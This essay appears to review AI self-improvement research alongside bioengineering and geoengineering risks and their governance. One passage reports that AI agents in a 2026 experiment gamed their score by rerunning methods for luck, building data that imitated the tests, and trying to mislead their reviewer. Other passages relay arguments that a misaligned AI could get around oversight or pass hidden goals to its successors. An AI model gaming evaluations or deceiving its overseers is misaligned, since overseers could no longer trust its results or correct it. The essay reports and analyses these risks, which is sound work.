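In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour the method closed, averaged over three to five tests. Agents could not copy answers from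 a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities.

The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans were paid $150.

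Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had one attempt and never saw a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 methods, which overstates their performance because some high scores are luck. Two other results matter more for the idea of a self-improving cycle. First, agents that began from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Second, Claude Sonnet 5 did a useful part of the work of making a slightly more capable model, Opus 4.8. It spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version, which then scored 65 per cent on a test of good behaviour, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full training.

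In an earlier experiment in 2026, nine agents looked for ways to train a model without giving it the correct answers. Anthropic reported that after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means matching a model trained with the answers.

All these tasks came with a score, but much of research is deciding what to work on, which has no score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this skill by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. The reference answers came from experienced researchers, who rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements and rated them again. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the reference answer 77 per cent of the time on the 92 pairs they kept. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and most models were close to the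 50 per cent expected from guessing.

With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction. The human standard of 77 per cent is also less reliable than it seems, because researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before discussion and before Baig and colleagues filtered out the less clear-cut cases. The models may lack judgment, but the experts themselves disagreed on many of the proposals.

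*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by comparing AI proposals with what researchers went on to do. Six models read the literature as it stood in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, which the study then compared with papers published in 2026. The models took up the same problems as human researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. When experts rated proposals without knowing who had written them, the ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which is some evidence that they were not good ideas everyone else had missed.

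It is harder to establish how much all this speeds up research at the leading companies. The most relevant public evidence comes from OpenAI, which announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* explains that OpenAI means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI also showed that every category of its research activity had risen since the start of the year, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

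The figures show that OpenAI is doing more research, but not how much sooner the next advance will come. In the model above, if λ were 0.5, doubling the research effort would raise the growth rate by only 41 per cent. Research activity can also rise because a company hires people or buys chips. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was worried enough about the pace to call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

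### Ord's doubts about an explosion

Toby Ord, the philosopher who estimated existential risk at one in six, thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. He explains why in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026.

Ord describes today's AI self-improvement as a gradual loop involving thousands of researchers and AI systems, in which AI takes over coding and simple experiments first, and perhaps more later. He contrasts this with an older picture in which a single program rewrites its own code and becomes superintelligent before anyone can react. He thinks the gradual loop is somewhat safer because people stay involved and can correct things that go wrong.

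He also doubts that coding is the bottleneck in research. If coding takes up half the time on a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast. The rest of the work is choosing experiments, noticing which conceptual problems matter and inventing new designs, and in July Ord did not think AI had shown it could do these things. Even if AI could replace every human researcher, progress might level off as problems became more complex or ran into fundamental limits, which in the model means that β might be too large.

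Russell gave a similar list in 2016, writing that AI had no practical way to invent a useful concept such as "electron" or a useful high-level action such as "write slides for tomorrow's lecture". AI agents now make slides on request, and Ord's doubts are mostly about whether AI can invent useful concepts.

Ord also argues that a superintelligence would need experience. He compares one fresh from a data centre to a brilliant graduate who could learn any job but would still have to start at the bottom. Running a large company, for example, takes relationships, trust and a memory of how earlier crises went. He thinks AI could take anywhere from six months to 20 years to gain such experience, depending on the job. This is a good reason to expect a delay before superintelligence transforms the economy. It is a weaker reason to doubt an intelligence explosion inside an AI company, where the system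 has been doing AI research from the start.

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra is less convinced that bottlenecks will slow progress. In *It's Crunch Time* (2026), an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, she argues that widespread automation that builds on itself may meet fewer of them than many people expect. Chen's experiment gives her some support, since human direction made no difference to the agents' results. But the researchers had already chosen the problems and built the tests, which Ord considers the hard part. Ord says growth could be explosive if AI research is mostly hill-climbing, meaning small changes that researchers keep whenever the score improves. The agents were very good at this. Ord and those who expect an explosion disagree mainly about how much of AI research is hill-climbing, while the experiments so far have mostly tested whether AI can do it, which both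 sides accept.

A smaller speed-up would still worry him. AI might accelerate work on capabilities more than work on safety, and Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an AI works alone for days. Ord also points out that a model secretly pursuing its own ends could pass them on to the next model it helped design. If five years of progress arrived in one, society might miss the minor accidents that usually prompt people to make a technology safer. A company a year ahead when the cycle began could soon be many years ahead in effect, which would concentrate power and encourage others to race.

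### Goals that nobody intended

In Russell's account, people lose control of a system only if its objectives differ from the ones they meant to give it. His chapter describes how ordinary reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with a reward for success, can produce such a system. The reward is only evidence of what people want, but a system that treats it as the goal could get the most reward by manipulating the people who give it.

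The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment provide a mild example. They cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases an agent reran the same method to try for a luckier score, in ten it built training data that imitated the tests, and in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals, with some attempts counted in more than one group. The rules were explicit, so these were not simply misunderstandings. The agents pursued a high score at the expense of the better training method it was supposed to measure.

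The most common offence, repeating an experiment, is also the least sinister, since repetition is normally good practice. One agent called it "the rational move", although it had also described the exercise as a lottery. The eight attempts to mislead are more troubling because deception would matter far more in a system with greater powers.

None of this amounts to a loss of control. That would require a system to have an objective that lasts from one task to the next and enough ability to pursue it against human opposition, and people would have to fail to correct it in time. An agent that cheats on a test may have no aim beyond the test. But the cheating weakens the assumption that a capable system will do what its instructions plainly mean, because these agents could outdo experienced researchers and still sometimes broke the rules they were given.

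The agents' success in reducing deception and power seeking is encouraging but also inconclusive. When the agents worked on a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so a model can learn to pass a test without changing much else. Using several tests helped, but Chen and colleagues did not check whether the better behaviour would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a model would go through in a self-improving cycle.

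### What Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2025

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to these dangers in his 2025 review of human extinction, which describes three ways AI might lead to global catastrophe. AI could make war more destructive or help a military crisis escalate. It could advance other sciences, such as biology, faster than people can understand or govern the results. People could also lose control of general AI with superhuman abilities in thinking and planning. He calls this last scenario the most discussed and the one most directly linked to extinction.

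Ó hÉigeartaigh explains that a highly capable system whose goals did not fully match human ones might treat human oversight as an obstacle and get around it. It might then alter the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes, and people would die because the system was indifferent to their survival. This is close to Russell's argument, and Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a later book by Russell on the difficulty of giving AI the right goals.

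"Technological Wild Cards" cites Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. It also cites Ord's estimate of a one in ten risk from AI with the wrong goals over the next century. Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that many leading researchers think such outcomes highly unlikely. The survey shows that the worry is common among AI researchers, but they have no special experience of extinction on which to base their estimates.

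The argument in 2016 relied mostly on the self-improving cycle, which the review's discussion of AI does not mention. The danger the review describes requires only a very capable system with the wrong goals, however long it took to build, so the danger would remain even if λ turned out to be smaller than β.

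## Engineered organisms, geoengineering and the case for acting early

Besides AI, Ó hÉigeartaigh looks for wild cards in two other fields, bioengineering and geoengineering. He expects both to help with existing dangers, such as epidemics and warming, but fears that an accident or a decision by a few people could harm everybody else.

### Viruses that escape

Ó hÉigeartaigh ranks natural epidemics among the most worrying global threats. In BBVA OpenMind's Spanish edition of the essay, he writes that the 2014 Ebola outbreak exposed poor preparation, and that the world was lucky the disease did not spread through the air after a long incubation. COVID-19 arrived about three years after the essay. It spread through the air, often from people who had no symptoms yet, and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. This was an enormous disaster,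 but a recoverable one by the essay's standards.

Research on viruses might help prevent the next outbreak. The most disputed kind is gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new properties, such as a changed ability to spread. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter of a British government report, describes the dispute over experiments that made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work helped with vaccines and surveillance for dangerous strains. Opponents replied that it did little for vaccines, that natural samples reach laboratories too slowly for the results to help surveillance, and that mutations interact, so a result in one strain may not hold in another.

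Ó hÉigeartaigh reports the view of some experts that the chance of an accidental release, though low, may outweigh the benefits. He gives three examples:

- **The influenza of 1977.** A strain almost identical to ones from decades earlier reappeared and spread around the world. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that many people suspect a laboratory leak.
- **Foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright.** In 2007 the disease broke out on farms near an English site where laboratories worked with the virus. Investigators concluded that it had come from the site, probably through faulty drains.
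- **Mousepox.** In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made a mouse virus far deadlier. According to Beckstead and Ord, it killed 60 per cent of infected mice, even those with immunity to the original virus.

The first example is weaker than it looks. Ó hÉigeartaigh's source for it, Rozo and Gronvall's *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), agrees that the outbreak was probably not natural but finds an escape from a vaccine trial very plausible too. It concludes that the episode has limited relevance to gain-of-function research. The Pirbright virus had not gained any new function either, and the mousepox virus never escaped. The examples show that viruses escape from research sites and that scientists can accidentally make a virus deadlier, but none of them involves both.

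### COVID-19 and the American ban

Some people think COVID-19 is such a case. In June 2025, a WHO advisory group of 27 experts reported that the available evidence suggests the virus passed from animals to people (WHO, 2025). The group could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about safety in the city's laboratories. In February 2026, 23 of the original members repeated this judgment in *COVID's origins*, writing that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin (Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues, 2026).

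American officials lean towards a research-related origin for COVID-19. HealthDay's *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low* reported that in January 2025 the CIA judged such an origin more likely, but with low confidence and without new intelligence. The agency still considered both origins plausible. The White House has since put up a page that presents a leak as fact, and the office of the US intelligence director, in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026), describes gain-of-function work in Wuhan as "widely viewed" as the source. The number of people who hold a view is poor evidence for it, and the WHO group's scientists do not share this one. Proof of a leak would not settle the argument about gain-of-function research either, because a laboratory can also leak an unmodified virus collected from nature.

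The United States has acted without waiting for an answer. It paused funding for some gain-of-function work in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017. On 5 May 2025, the day before a newer oversight policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and an end to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised the government on the policy, saw no practical reason for the delay (Reason, 2025).

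The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that it restricts dangerous gain-of-function research and certain research abroad, and that it replaces a limited list of pathogens with a judgment about what an experiment could lead to. This addresses the essay's worry better than a list does, because a list of human diseases would not have flagged mousepox as dangerous, but a judgment is harder to apply consistently. According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), detailed guidance was due within a further 120 days, and the affected research would stay on hold until the agency had set its own requirements. Because the policy governs federal funding, it also has little effect on work that companies or other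 governments pay for.

### Tools in more hands

Ó hÉigeartaigh also worried about wider access to the tools of synthetic biology, which aims to design living things that do useful jobs, such as bacteria that make medicines or break down waste. By 2016 these tools had become cheap enough for community laboratories and even some people working at home. He admired this "citizen science" and noted that the field's leaders took safety seriously and that the FBI worked closely with them. Still, he expected it to become harder to keep track of who had the tools, and left open how easily anyone could balance wide access against the risk of accidents and misuse.

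Beckstead and Ord were more pessimistic. They thought engineered pathogens would be much harder to control than nuclear weapons, which need far more equipment and knowledge. They wrote that within a few decades a single undetected terrorist group might be able to make and use such a pathogen.

Companies that make DNA to order are one place to intervene, because they can check both the customer and the sequence. In May 2025, Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the rules on these checks for federally funded researchers.

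The essay treats AI and biology as separate wild cards, although it lists the effects of one field on another as hard to foresee. AI developers now treat the combination as one of the main dangers of their systems. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In July OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies applied similar safeguards to their later flagship models that year.

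These are companies' judgments of their own products, but outside tests support them. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked about practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8 per cent right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. A novice with written answers would still need manual skill and a laboratory, so the test is better evidence of the loss of one obstacle, the need for expert advice, than of the overall danger. The essay took that obstacle for granted, since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about tools and knowledge spreading among people and did not consider a machine that could advise them.

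The 2026 American policy deals with this only lightly. It sets up an interagency group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology, including research done entirely on computers, but does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

### Cooling the planet with particles

Stratospheric aerosol injection would keep reflective particles in the upper atmosphere so that slightly less sunlight reached the ground. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991 and cooled the world by around half a degree Celsius for a year or two.

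The particles fall out within about that time, so somebody has to keep replacing them. They also do nothing about carbon dioxide, which would go on acidifying the oceans. If emissions continued and the injections then stopped, the warming that the particles had masked would come back quickly. If they had been masking one degree, climate models suggest that most of it would return within one or two decades, whereas at recent rates the world takes about 40 years to warm by that much. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks ecosystems and societies would cope far worse with such rapid warming than with gradual warming.

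A brief interruption to solar geoengineering would not make temperatures jump. Parker and Irvine, in *The Risk of Termination Shock from Solar Geoengineering* (2018), argue that countries with spare equipment would have some months to restart it before that happened, and every country would have a strong reason to do so. The danger is greatest if something else, such as a nuclear war, has already left nobody able to restart it. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries about this sort of chain of disasters elsewhere in the essay.

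Ó hÉigeartaigh presents the debate over geoengineering research fairly. Critics fear that geoengineering will become an excuse to avoid cutting emissions, or think it irresponsible to interfere so deeply with the planet. Supporters say it could buy time, and that without research nobody could make an informed decision if the climate situation became desperate.

Geoengineering research was nearly all theoretical in 2016, with minimal field tests, and it had progressed little by 2025. Harvard researchers planned a small balloon experiment for years, called off a test flight in Sweden in 2021 after the Saami Council and environmental groups objected, and abandoned the project in 2024. In May 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £56.8 million into 21 projects on cooling the climate. Five included possible small outdoor experiments, and the one aimed at the stratosphere would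 use a balloon to expose tiny samples of mineral dust to conditions there and bring them back down.

Private companies have moved faster. The American start-up Make Sunsets has released balloons of sulphur dioxide since 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. In response, Mexico announced a ban in 2023. Another company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own particles. Some American states have outlawed releases meant to alter the climate or weather. Tennessee banned them in 2024, and Florida made them a crime in 2025, punishable by up to five years in prison.

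Ó hÉigeartaigh asks whether one country should have the right to geoengineer the climate, and how the world could decide together when countries differ in what they stand to lose. A 2014 case study he wrote with the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, printed in Beckstead and Ord's chapter, had warned that a single nation or "even a wealthy individual" could make the decision. Make Sunsets shows that a small company can start without asking anybody, but its balloons have no measurable effect on the climate. A real programme would need a fleet of high-flying aircraft for decades, which other governments could easily detect and try to stop, so a large state acting alone is the more realistic worry. No binding treaty settles whether a state may do this, and in 2024 countries could not even agree to set up a UN expert group to study the matter.

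### Acting before the danger is clear

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues from these cases and from AI that the chance to prevent a technology's worst effects may be brief, and may come early in its development, long before it is mature and widely available. Later, too many people have the technology and depend on it. This is why he wants such long preparation for advanced AI, covering both its technical design and its governance.

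Acting early is hard because people understand a technology least when it is new. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): a technology is easy to control before anyone knows what needs controlling, but control has become slow and expensive by the time they know.

Beckstead and Ord describe a 2009 meeting of about 20 leading AI researchers who doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale, and who suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. In a 2012 survey, by contrast, the typical respondent gave an 8 per cent chance that human-level AI would be extremely bad for humanity, though only 29 of the 100 researchers approached had replied. Beckstead and Ord did not put much trust in either result, but thought the disagreement was a reason to investigate.

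Whether to act early on such thin evidence depends partly on how the possible harm compares with the cost of precautions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one new technology in ten turns out to be dangerous, and that acting early prevents the harm 60 per cent of the time, while acting late prevents it 10 per cent of the time. Early action means paying for precautions on all ten technologies, while late action means paying only for the dangerous one. If precautions cost the same for each technology, early action is better when the harm would cost more than 18 times as much as the precautions for one technology. Safety research easily meets that threshold if the harm might be extinction. A ban is harder to justify, because giving up nine useful technologies could be very expensive.

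Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that there will be false alarms. To address the dilemma, he proposes looking for faint warning signs and for thresholds beyond which a technology would change the world, while working on principles that don't depend on the details. He writes that nobody before 1960 could have predicted everything the internet would do, but people could have thought about what a worldwide communications network might mean. He also proposes responsible innovation, which combines forecasting with wide consultation while a technology is still being developed. The 2009 meeting did badly on consultation because it included none of the researchers who were worried.

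Warning signs are easier to recognise afterwards. In June 2017, a few months after the book came out, Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the network design behind today's language models. Most of its experiments were on translation, so someone looking for steps towards general AI could easily have classed it as narrow AI.

### A threshold that has mostly arrived

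Ó hÉigeartaigh's example of a threshold is the point at which solar power with storage becomes more affordable than fossil fuels. The investment bank Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2025) compares the lifetime cost of electricity from new American plants without subsidies:

| New plant | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Large solar farm | $38–78 |
| Large solar farm with batteries | $50–131 |
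| Efficient gas plant | $48–109 |
| Coal plant | $71–173 |
| Gas plant for peak demand | $149–251 |

By these figures, solar with batteries is cheaper than a peak-demand gas plant everywhere, often cheaper than coal, and competitive with efficient gas at good sites. But the batteries hold only about four hours of output, so the comparison doesn't cover a whole night. In *Solar Electricity Every Hour of Every Day Is Here* (2025), the energy think tank Ember estimated that a plant in sunny Las Vegas could supply constant power for 97 per cent of the year at $104 per megawatt-hour, less than new coal at $118. A cloudy northern city in winter would need far more panels and batteries.

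So the world has crossed the threshold in some places and for some uses. Ó hÉigeartaigh chose a good indicator, because anyone can measure it and it came before a surge in solar building. It was a less reliable sign that the climate problem was improving. Existing fossil-fuel plants are often cheaper to run than new plants are to build, and scientists projected record fossil carbon emissions for 2025.

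AI companies also base their biological safeguards on thresholds, but published prices can't show whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic tightened its protections before it knew whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, risking the kind of false alarm that Ó hÉigeartaigh was willing to accept.

### From Asilomar to the ethics boards

Ó hÉigeartaigh cites the 1975 Asilomar conference as a model of scientists acting early. Biologists had paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and at Asilomar they agreed to resume them under safety measures that grew stricter with the estimated risk. The US government turned the agreement into guidelines the next year, which was easy because it funded most of the research.

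He also mentions recent summits on editing human genes. The first, in December 2015, concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The summit's conclusion had not stopped him, but it gave other scientists a clear standard by which to condemn him.

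On AI, Ó hÉigeartaigh was encouraged by the Partnership on AI, which brought together five leading companies, and by the ethics groups that top laboratories had set up. The Partnership still exists and has added many charities and universities. In 2023 it published guidance on releasing powerful models safely. But its advice is voluntary, and the digital rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying it had found no sign that the Partnership had changed how member companies behaved.

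The ethics groups did worse. Google promised one when it bought DeepMind in 2014, but never published the names of its members. Its later external council on AI ethics lasted about a week in 2019 before a staff revolt over the membership ended it. Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team in 2023, although it kept a separate office for responsible AI. A company can ignore or close an ethics group it sets up, usually just when the group's advice becomes inconvenient. Asilomar was backed by a funder that could refuse to pay, and the AI groups had nothing comparable.

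### Laws on advanced AI

Governments can supply that force. The most ambitious attempt so far is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it came into force in 2024. Its history also illustrates Collingridge's dilemma. The first draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations, as systems like ChatGPT spread.

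The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that helps to choose job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed weren't ready. This is a fair reason to delay a particular rule, but postponement uses up the early period that Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to spend on preparation. The separate duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for the risks he had in mind, have applied since August 2025.

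In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. An article in Reason in November argued that it would criminalise AI that people already use.

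The bill takes up an option that the essay leaves out. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh's case study helps to explain the omission. They wrote that not using geoengineering was feasible and perhaps even the default, but that the commercial incentives for other risky technologies would probably be so strong that the task was to steer development. The incentives in AI have been as strong as they expected. Strong incentives make a ban difficult but not impossible, and the American rules on gain-of-function research show that a government will sometimes stop work that scientists want to do.

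Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The ban would come early in Ó hÉigeartaigh's sense, because people still choose the problems and direct the research. Lawmakers would have to decide how much of the research an AI may do before the ban applies, and AI already writes most of the leading companies' code.
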